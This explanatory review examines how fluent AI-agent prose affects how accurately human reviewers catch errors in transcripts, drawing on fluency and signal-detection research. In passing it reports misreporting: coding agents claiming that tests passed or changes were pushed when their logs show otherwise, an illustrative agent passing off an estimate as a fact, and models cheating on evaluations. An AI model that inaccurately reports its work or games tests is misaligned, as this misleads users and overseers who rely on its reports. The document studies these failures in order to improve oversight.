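# Why fluent presentation makes human reviewers miss errors in long agent transcripts

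## What reviewers of agent transcripts do, and how their accuracy is measured

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a code runner. Each run leaves a record called a transcript, which papers also call a trace, trajectory or log. A reviewer is a person who reads some or all of the transcript and decides whether to accept the work.

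Language models write clear, confident prose whether or not the work behind it is sound. Psychologists call how easy a text is to read and process its fluency. A fluent transcript may make reviewers miss errors they would have caught in a clumsier one. This is hard to test because other factors also make reviewers miss errors. Transcripts are long, reviewers get tired, and agents are right often enough that people develop automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves.

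### What a transcript contains

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are the request, the available tools and any standing instructions. In the loop, the model writes reasoning and usually calls a tool, and the result or error message feeds into the next step. The loop repeats until the agent stops on its own or hits a limit on steps, time or cost.

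A loop can take a few steps or thousands. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 web-browsing runs, which averaged about twelve steps. Coding runs tend to be longer.

Suppose a user asks an agent what a day at an aquarium costs for two adults and a ten-year-old. The agent opens the ticket page, and the tool result, which is the text of that page, lists an adult price of $30 but no child price. Two more searches don't find one. In its reasoning, the agent notes that child tickets often cost about two thirds of the adult price and estimates $20. Its final report, which the user reads, gives a total of $80 for two adult tickets at $30 each and one child ticket at $20. The real child price is $24, so the correct total is $84.

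Most of this invented run would pass a check, since the agent went to the right website and did the arithmetic correctly. The word "estimate" appears once, in the middle of the reasoning, and not in the final report. To catch the error, a reviewer has to notice that no tool result contains a child price. The example is modelled on a real case. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent estimated a youth ticket price in six runs, and only three of the six participants noticed.

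In an agent transcript, the model writes the reasoning and the final report, while the software around it records the tool calls and their results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used that difference to compare what coding agents reported with what they had done. Across 5,115 sessions with real developers, the final report referred to about one action in eleven. A low share is to be expected, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log.

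One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no push. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They had drawn those claims from the ones that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so this result can't be used as an error rate for reports in general.

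Even a complete transcript may not show whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent can end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Reviewers therefore sometimes have to check evidence outside the transcript.

### Who reads them

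The first readers are the users who asked for the work. They usually come back after the run has finished and want to know whether they can rely on the answer. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many participants looked at the final result first, and some opened the rest only if something in the result seemed wrong.

Developers who use coding agents are in much the same position, except that they can also read the changed code and run it. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers monitored the agent little while it worked and mostly reviewed afterwards. In an interview study cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

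Evaluators, who test agents for AI companies, research groups and governments, read transcripts for another reason. They often have an answer key and already know whether the run passed, so they read to learn how the agent reached its result. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the fix from the project's version history, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the pass/fail score is the same in both cases. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using AI tools to find runs in which a model cheated on a test.

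Evaluators rarely read every transcript in full. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) say that reading all the transcripts in a large dataset is impractical and recommend reading a sample. Good candidates are runs of different lengths, runs that barely passed or failed, and successes with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, which covers more runs but skips the middle, where the estimate appears in the aquarium run.

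Other reviewers label data that developers use to train and test models, so their mistakes can have wider effects than a user's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. Two of their eight datasets, together containing 746 items, concern agent behaviour. Careful labelling is slow. The two researchers who labelled the 96 web runs for Zhang and colleagues needed about 20 hours to decide which steps a reader would have to see to verify the answer.

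### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In the simplest case, a reviewer either accepts or rejects a run, and the run is either right or wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong runs that the reviewer rejects. Accepting a wrong run is a false acceptance, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not distinguish between these two mistakes. If 80 runs in 100 are right, a reviewer who accepts every run without reading it is 80% accurate but has a catch rate of zero.

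In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters' accuracy differed widely between items that the AI model Sonnet had answered correctly and items it had got wrong. Working without AI help, and with three raters voting on each item, they were right on 62.5% of items overall, but on about 76% of those Sonnet had got right and 36.7% of those it had got wrong. These figures aren't catch rates, because the raters were answering the questions themselves rather than reviewing Sonnet's answers, and because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Still, the items Sonnet got wrong are the ones where a human check could help.

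Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates how well people tell two things apart from how inclined they are to give one answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who oversee AI. The idea is that each run arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong runs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects any run whose suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. If "the run is wrong" is the signal to detect, the formulas in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, become:

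d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The first measure, d', measures discrimination as the distance, in standard deviations, between the reviewer's average suspicion for wrong runs and for right ones. When d' is 0, the reviewer can't tell them apart. The second, c, measures response bias as the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c here means the reviewer leans towards accepting.

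Papers differ in what they count as the signal, so the sign of c can mean different things. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means that a person tends to accept what the AI recommends.

### A hundred runs and three reviewers

In a hypothetical example, three reviewers each check the same 100 runs, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A accepts 76 of the 80 right runs, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 79 of the right runs and rejects 10 of the wrong ones. Reviewer C accepts 76 of the right runs, as A does, and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, as B does.

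| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong runs approved | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 6 | 90% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 50% | 1.25% | 10 | 89% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| C | 50% | 5% | 10 | 86% | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Reviewers A and B differ by one percentage point in accuracy and have practically the same discrimination, meaning the ability to tell wrong runs from right ones. B accepts ten wrong runs and A accepts six, because B wants more evidence before rejecting a run. C accepts as many wrong runs as B, but because of worse discrimination.

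Polish could do harm in either way. It might make all runs look a little more trustworthy, whether right or wrong. A reviewer who kept the same threshold would then reject fewer of both, and A would turn into B. Or it might lower suspicion only of wrong runs, as when the final report presents an estimate as a plain price. The catch rate would then fall while false alarms stayed the same, and A would turn into C. In this case c also rises, from 0.6 to 0.8, because the midpoint between right and wrong runs has moved. A higher c is therefore not enough to show that discrimination is intact, and one has to check d' as well.

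The best remedy depends on which problem a reviewer has. Asking B to be stricter would work fairly well, because B would have to reject three or four of the 80 right runs to reach A's catch rate of 70%. C would have to reject ten or eleven, so the better remedy for C is to change what the reviewer sees, so that wrong runs look wrong again. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar case in industry, where quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity instead.

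How far a reviewer should lean towards acceptance depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. When four runs in five are right and both mistakes are equally harmful, a reviewer with A's discrimination gets the most decisions right at a c of about 0.6, which is where A already is. If approving a wrong run does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best c is zero. At that c, the reviewer would catch about 17 of the 20 wrong runs and reject about 11 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy would be only 86%, so lower accuracy can go with better oversight.

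These measures assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong runs. Researchers can't test that assumption with simple accept-or-reject decisions; they need graded answers such as confidence ratings. The measures are also unstable in small samples. B's d' of 2.2 is based on one false alarm, and with two it would be 2.0. With none, d' has no finite value, and a common fix, counting half a false alarm, gives 2.5.

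Bias has also shifted without a significant change in accuracy in a real experiment. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, which was the signal in this study, and their c was between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than in the group without AI. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d' but no different c, so there is little reason to expect expertise alone to correct such a shift.

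Few experiments have asked people to judge real agent runs, and those few were small. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 participants in each of their three studies, Zhang and colleagues had 14, and Wu and colleagues had 20. The rest of the evidence is indirect. It comes from related tasks, such as working on word puzzles, reviewing code, taking AI advice or judging short model answers, and may not hold for someone reading a fifty-step run.

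## How ease of reading becomes a sign of truth

Psychologists usually describe fluency as misleading people in four steps. First, a text is easy to process, perhaps because the type is clear, the sentences are simple or the claim is familiar. Second, the reader feels this ease, often without knowing why. Third, the reader takes the feeling as a sign that the claim is true or that the writer is competent. Fourth, a reader who already believes the claim checks it less.

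Each step needs its own evidence. If people rate easy-to-read statements as truer, that supports the third step, but they might still check just as carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them. The experiments below used single sentences, short passages or chatbot answers, so they can show that fluency affects judgement, but not how many errors it makes a reviewer miss.

### Clear print and repeated claims

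Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested the third step by changing only the colour of the print. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often.

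The effect was small. Average ratings for the easier and harder statements differed by about 0.13 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so a rating drawn at random from the easier statements would be higher than one drawn from the harder statements about 54 times in 100. The effect may also be unreliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but were no more likely to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

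Repetition has a larger and better established effect. In a typical experiment, people read trivia statements and later rate how true they are, mixed in with new ones. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies. A statement's truth rating rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second time people rated it, and repeated statements scored about 0.5 higher than new ones. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that some null results were never published. After correcting for this, the team estimated the effect at 0.37.

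A transcript can repeat a claim too. In the aquarium run, the child price of $20 appears in the agent's reasoning and again in the final report, so a reviewer who reads both sees it twice. The wording needn't be identical, since in the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, repeating the gist had at least as strong an effect as repeating the exact words.

It's less certain that fluency is why repeated statements seem true. Repeated statements are easier to process, but Ye and colleagues also describe a rival explanation, the referential theory. On this view, encountering a claim strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions, and people judge the claim true because those links fit together. Both explanations can be right. But if memory links explain most of the effect, the repetition studies are weak evidence about how reviewers judge well-written text they are reading for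 the first time.

Repetition also raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts (0.46 and 0.33, not a significant difference). This looks more like a shift in response bias than a loss of discrimination, as in the change from reviewer A to reviewer B in the earlier example. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports a similar result from a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. Repetition moved their starting point closer to "true", and it may also have made them gather evidence for "true" faster.

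Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, review simulated societies whose members are language models. They define the "fluency fallacy" as a failure of discrimination, in which evaluators can't tell valid decisions from invalid ones when both come with a fluent justification. To measure it, they propose asking how often evaluators rate a valid decision as more plausible than an invalid one. A result near 50% would mean that the evaluators were guessing. The researchers expect fluency to damage discrimination, but they haven't run the test, so this is still a hypothesis.

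### Why the cue used to work

Trusting easy-to-read text is reasonable if such text is usually true. Unkelbach (2007) argued in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people learn from experience to associate ease of reading with truth. If so, they should also be able to learn the opposite. In one of his experiments, after training in which fluency was paired with falsehood, participants judged easy-to-read statements less likely to be true. In another, training with colour contrast also reversed the effect of repetition.

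People find statements they know to be true easier to read than statements they know to be false, but the difference disappears when they don't know whether a statement is true. Ease of reading therefore reflects what readers already believe, so it is little help to someone reviewing an agent's work on an unfamiliar subject.

Readers also had reason to trust good prose because writing clearly about a technical subject used to take education and a good deal of editing. Someone who had put in that effort was more likely to know the subject, so polish was an imperfect sign of competence. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the theory of costly signals from economics and biology, which holds that a signal is reliable only when it is too hard to fake. A language model produces the same polish easily, whether or not the content is right.

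Suppose half of all reports are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones are well written, compared with 20% of the unsound ones. A reader who sees good prose can then be 80% confident that the report is sound. Once a model writes every report well, good prose no longer helps distinguish sound reports from unsound ones, so the reader should be only 50% confident, but someone who still judges reports by their prose will be 80% confident.

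By this argument, polish has become a less reliable sign of truth, but experiments are needed to find out whether readers still rely on it. Unkelbach's training results suggest that they could stop, but reviewers would first have to learn which fluent reports were wrong, and many never do.

### Readers facing machine-age prose

Zhang, Huang and colleagues recruited 81 people online, excluding anyone who claimed expertise in the topics. Each read three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated how factual each one was from 0 to 10. Some summaries were true, and the researchers fabricated others to match them in length, tone and scholarly style, inventing details such as a "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B".

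Each participant saw one summary with no signal, one with a "Made with AI" label, and one with a provenance signal, which was a panel showing the number of verified claims and their sources. The topics in brackets affect how to interpret the averages.

| Display | False summaries | True summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) |
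| Provenance signal | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) |

With no signal, the false summaries scored slightly higher than the true ones, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .43). The paper presents this as confirmation that readers fall into a "fluency trap". Some participants did say they judged by style, including one who went by "how the text was worded and flowed". But every summary was fluent, so there were no badly written ones for comparison. People who know nothing about the history of silk might have been just as unable to tell true from false in badly written summaries.

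Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that the two averages are equal. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points either way, so true summaries could still have an advantage of about 0.7 points. And the comparison mixes truth with topic, because the only true summary without a signal was the one on quantum computing.

The same problem affects the label, so the experiment can't rule out that the label did nothing. The paper concludes that it works as a crude warning, which lowered trust in false text without restoring much confidence in true text. But the gap of −0.5 without a signal and the gap of +1.7 with the label would both also appear if readers simply rated true summaries about 0.6 points higher than false ones, and anything about quantum computing about 1.1 points lower than the other topics.

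The evidence for the provenance signal is stronger, since its gap of 4.15 points is far too large for a topic effect of that size to explain. The result shows that people use a correct signal when they get one. The researchers set the panel by hand so that it was always right, and they call this result an upper bound. On 200 machine-written answers, the automatic version scored a true answer above a false one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

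Readers can often tell true from false without relying on how easy a text is to read. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news, a large effect (d = 1.12), and they erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Most people have some background knowledge about the news, and a reviewer may have less to go on when an agent reports the result of a database query. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that people will believe a text just because it is well formed.

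### When readers can compare the text with its source

Reviewers of transcripts often have evidence to compare with the agent's account. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation. Their 306 participants saw an original English text beside a version that a system had supposedly translated into Chinese and back, and they rated that version. The researchers had actually prepared two versions of each text. ChatGPT wrote one to be easy to read, and a researcher revised the other to restore content that the first had dropped.

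People never preferred the easier version, although they should have if ease of reading drove the ratings. For simple stories, they preferred the faithful version, by 5.85 to 5.27 on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, whose sentences averaged 72 words, the ratings were practically the same (5.23 and 5.21), even though the easier version had again lost much more of the original. It kept about 14% of the content words, while the faithful version kept 45%.

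So people noticed missing content when they could follow the source, and gave no sign of noticing when the source was hard. They might have relied on fluency instead in the second case, but the faithful version was also far easier to read than Marcus Aurelius, so this was a weak test of fluency. Mao and colleagues also collected ratings of the two versions in different periods rather than assigning people to them at random, and the simple and difficult texts differed in genre and length. Having the tool results on screen probably helps reviewers only if they understand the results well enough to compare them with the agent's account.

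Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied what evaluators do when they have to find the evidence themselves. Three evaluators and two analysts, all from the research team, assessed answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The last round used trick questions about things that don't exist. When asked how a UNESCO charter on AI education had changed, Gemini correctly answered that no such charter existed, but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected.

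The evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. They also marked down a clear and complete answer as too brief. The study set separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance, but the evaluators merged them into a general impression. These observations show how a plausible answer can pass review despite its errors, but they come from very few people. The study also didn't include less fluent versions of the same answers, so its results don't separate the effect of good writing from the effects of length and citations.

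### Hard-to-read type and careful thinking

The fourth step is that ease makes people check less, so difficulty should make them check more. Adam Alter and colleagues reported this effect in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students three short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved an average of 2.45 of the three, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font.

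The result became famous but did not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replications, about 7,400 people in all. They solved an average of 1.43 problems with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard one. The 95% confidence interval for the hard font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, which excludes an effect of any practical size.

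They also traced the original finding to a single problem, about machines making widgets. Only 4 of the 20 students in the normal-font group had solved it, although half of a larger sample of Princeton students could. If the normal-font group had done as well as that sample, the original difference wouldn't have been significant. The hard font also didn't help people of higher ability, although its defenders had suggested it would.

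People took slightly longer with the hard font, about 53 seconds instead of 50, but slower reading doesn't necessarily mean more careful checking. In one set of experiments, the hard font didn't make people less confident in their answers, which it should have done if they had mistaken difficulty in reading the problem for difficulty in solving it.

Noticing the error in a trick question is closer to what reviewers do. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. An earlier study had found that a hard-to-read font helped people notice, but Meyer and colleagues failed to replicate that result. For logical arguments, one replication succeeded and four failed. Meyer and colleagues thought hard-to-read fonts might still help memory, but *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, by Taylor, Sanson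 and colleagues, found no such benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to improve memory by being hard to read.

These failures undermine the fourth step more than the third. People may still believe an easy claim a little more readily, even if a hard font doesn't make them reason better. The founding experiments changed colours, fonts and the number of times people saw a sentence, so their results may not apply to writing style, which is the worry with agents. To test that directly, researchers would have to give reviewers well-written and badly written transcripts of the same length, containing the same errors.

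### Making output rougher on purpose

If polish misleads reviewers, developers could make agents write less smoothly. Making the text harder to see would slow reviewers down, and the font studies give no reason to expect it to improve their reasoning. Clumsy wording might work differently, but if it only made reviewers trust everything less, asking them to be stricter might work as well. Clumsy wording also makes the content harder to follow, and Mao and colleagues found that people failed to notice lost content when the source was difficult.

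A better idea is to make the weak points visible. In the aquarium run, the final report could give the child price as "$20, my estimate, because the site lists no child price". This is as easy to read as the original, and the reviewer can see what to check. Research on repetition offers some support for specific signals like this. In the studies pooled by Ye and colleagues, cues that a particular statement was false, such as a correction or an unreliable source, removed and even reversed the effect of repetition. But simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, and general warnings that some statements might be untrue made no significant difference.

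Judging whether a statement is true on first seeing it seems to weaken the later effect of repetition on belief. The effect was only 0.10 when people had done this, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. The benefit seems to fade after about two days, and these figures measure how much repetition raises belief, not how many errors people find.

Taillandier and colleagues would go further and remove the prose, so that evaluators judge an agent only from records of what it did. This would prevent a confident explanation from hiding a bad action. In the aquarium run, it would also remove the agent's reasoning, the only place where the word "estimate" appears.

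## How explanations and confident wording raise belief in wrong answers

Agents usually explain their answers, with more or less confidence. The experiments in this section varied the explanations and how confident the wording was, whereas most of the fluency studies varied print or repetition. Nearly all the participants were students, professionals or members of the public judging short answers from a language model, so the results apply better to reading an agent's final report than to reading its whole transcript.

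A bad reason in an explanation can reveal a wrong answer to a reviewer, but explanations usually give reasons for only one answer. To prepare an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, then to do the same for the wrong answer. It wrote a paragraph for each. For example, it argued both "no" and "yes" on whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A reader who sees only one of these paragraphs has to think of the objections alone.

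Detail can also look like a sign of effort. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer explanations and often found explanations compelling even when they had little content. Much of the text around a wrong answer may also be true. In the aquarium run, the adult price and the arithmetic were correct, so a reviewer checking the final report would agree with the agent several times before reaching the incorrect child price.

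These effects would shift response bias towards acceptance, making reviewers more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Explanations would improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, only if explanations of wrong answers looked worse. They didn't in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where participants rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

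### Longer answers and firmer wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested length and wording separately in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. They rated a right answer as more probable than a wrong one only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer and which users normally don't see, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that their explanations didn't convey. One reason the researchers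 suggest is that, once a model has committed to an answer, it produces text that fits it.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write responses of three lengths, saying in each that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest responses were about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of certainty. Another 179 people judged these versions.

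Each step toward firmer wording raised people's estimates that an answer was correct. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than responses with no reasons. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word responses. The Bayes factor for this comparison was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did.

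The researchers showed each question in every style, so the wording was unrelated to whether the model was right. A random "I am sure" is misleading, which may be why participants were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. The random wording can't explain the result for length, because the same mixture of wordings appeared at every length.

The participants also knew little about the exam questions. After seeing GPT-3.5's answers, they chose the correct option 51% of the time, about as often as the model did (52%). A longer physics argument doesn't teach much to readers who can't check it. The finding therefore applies best to reviewers outside their own field, and specialists might learn more from the extra detail.

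### What explanations and sources do to acceptance

Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses contained only the answer, and others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who didn't choose Theta's answer had in effect rejected it. The first two columns of figures below are group averages from the paper, and the last two are discrimination (d') and response bias (c), calculated from those averages.

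| Response contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the differences between rows matter more than the d' values themselves.

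Adding an explanation made people more willing to accept whatever Theta answered, raising c by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with or without sources, and changing d' much less. Adding sources made people better at telling when Theta was wrong, raising d' and leaving c almost unchanged. The catch rate was 22% for bare answers, 17% with an explanation and 32% with sources.

Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it included an explanation. A satisfying explanation may well make people check less, although the font experiments gave little reason to think that ease of reading does. But wanting to ask a question isn't the same as checking, and some of the questions may have been requests for the missing explanation.

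An earlier experiment found a larger effect. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether difficult claims were true. When ChatGPT's verdict was right, people who read its explanation were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people with no help. When its verdict was wrong, people who read the explanation were correct 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help.

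The evidence is less clear for reasoning traces, the text that some models generate before answering. Of the material tested in these studies, these traces are the closest to the reasoning in an agent's transcript. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74% and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. A full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers to 75% but left acceptance of wrong answers at 54%.

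The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Its figures for traces don't fit that conclusion well, because readers who saw traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

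### Is there a best length?

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked for a length at which people catch the most errors. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 ChatGPT outputs on a critical-thinking test. The outputs were 42 to 150 words long, and each had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. Seven were wrong. The table gives the estimates from the statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals.

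| Length | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Medium-length outputs scored best on both measures, so people weren't just being stricter with them. But the researchers sorted 15 different outputs into thirds by word count rather than writing each output at three lengths. Each third had only two or three wrong outputs if the wrong ones were evenly spread, so a single one that was easy to spot could have produced most of the advantage. The statistical model allowed for differences in question difficulty, but with so few questions it can't reliably separate difficulty from length. The intervals are wide, and the one for medium outputs overlaps both of the others. Longer outputs also took longer to read, and the study didn't measure reading time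 separately.

The kind of error also limits how far the result applies. The researchers left the analysis intact and changed only the conclusion, so a careful reader could catch the error by noticing that the two didn't match. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". In the aquarium run, the mistake is in the reasoning and the final price follows from it, so a reviewer who looked for a mismatch would find none.

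Steyvers and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about length, since it used the same questions at every length and had far more participants. But it compared how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones only for the longest and shortest responses, so an intermediate length could still be best. Neither study used text nearly as long as an agent's transcript.

### Persuasive explanations that changed little

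Some experiments from 2026 found that explanations had weaker effects, or even good ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) had 320 people predict whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, with either no explanation or one that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length, so the experiment comes closer than most to testing wording alone.

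Persuasion did not substantially reduce accuracy or make people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right, although the researchers had expected both. People followed the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the prediction, but this effect tapered off when the explanation became extremely persuasive. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

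People can accept more wrong predictions without becoming worse at judging their own certainty, so the result for confidence doesn't mean that the explanations were harmless. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have kept their confidence accurate. Reviewers of agents often don't get that feedback.

Another experiment, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found no effect of explanations on people's confidence in their decisions. Average confidence was 5.78 and 5.70 out of 7 for people who saw one of two kinds of explanation, and 5.78 for people who saw none. People were more confident when the AI system's certainty was high.

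*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation by showing them one after the other. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. No group took a third look without an explanation, so part of the increase in confidence may have come from having more time with the puzzle.

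When the same researchers used verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, explanations clearly helped. Students who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. Those who also read its explanation accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. Explanations written by human experts helped less. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and corrected errors, which is probably a copying mistake, but the differences are large.

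A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it also helps when the task and the explanation are both verbal, though the two studies also used different AI models. An explanation may help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they can compare it with the evidence, as with the source texts in Mao and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, it may just reassure them.

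An explanation may raise confidence regardless of its content. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that an explanation written for a different case raised language-model judges' confidence about as much as the correct one, and neither made their judgments significantly more accurate. Since the judges were not people, this is at most a reason to run the same test with people.

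### Sources, contradictions and stated doubt

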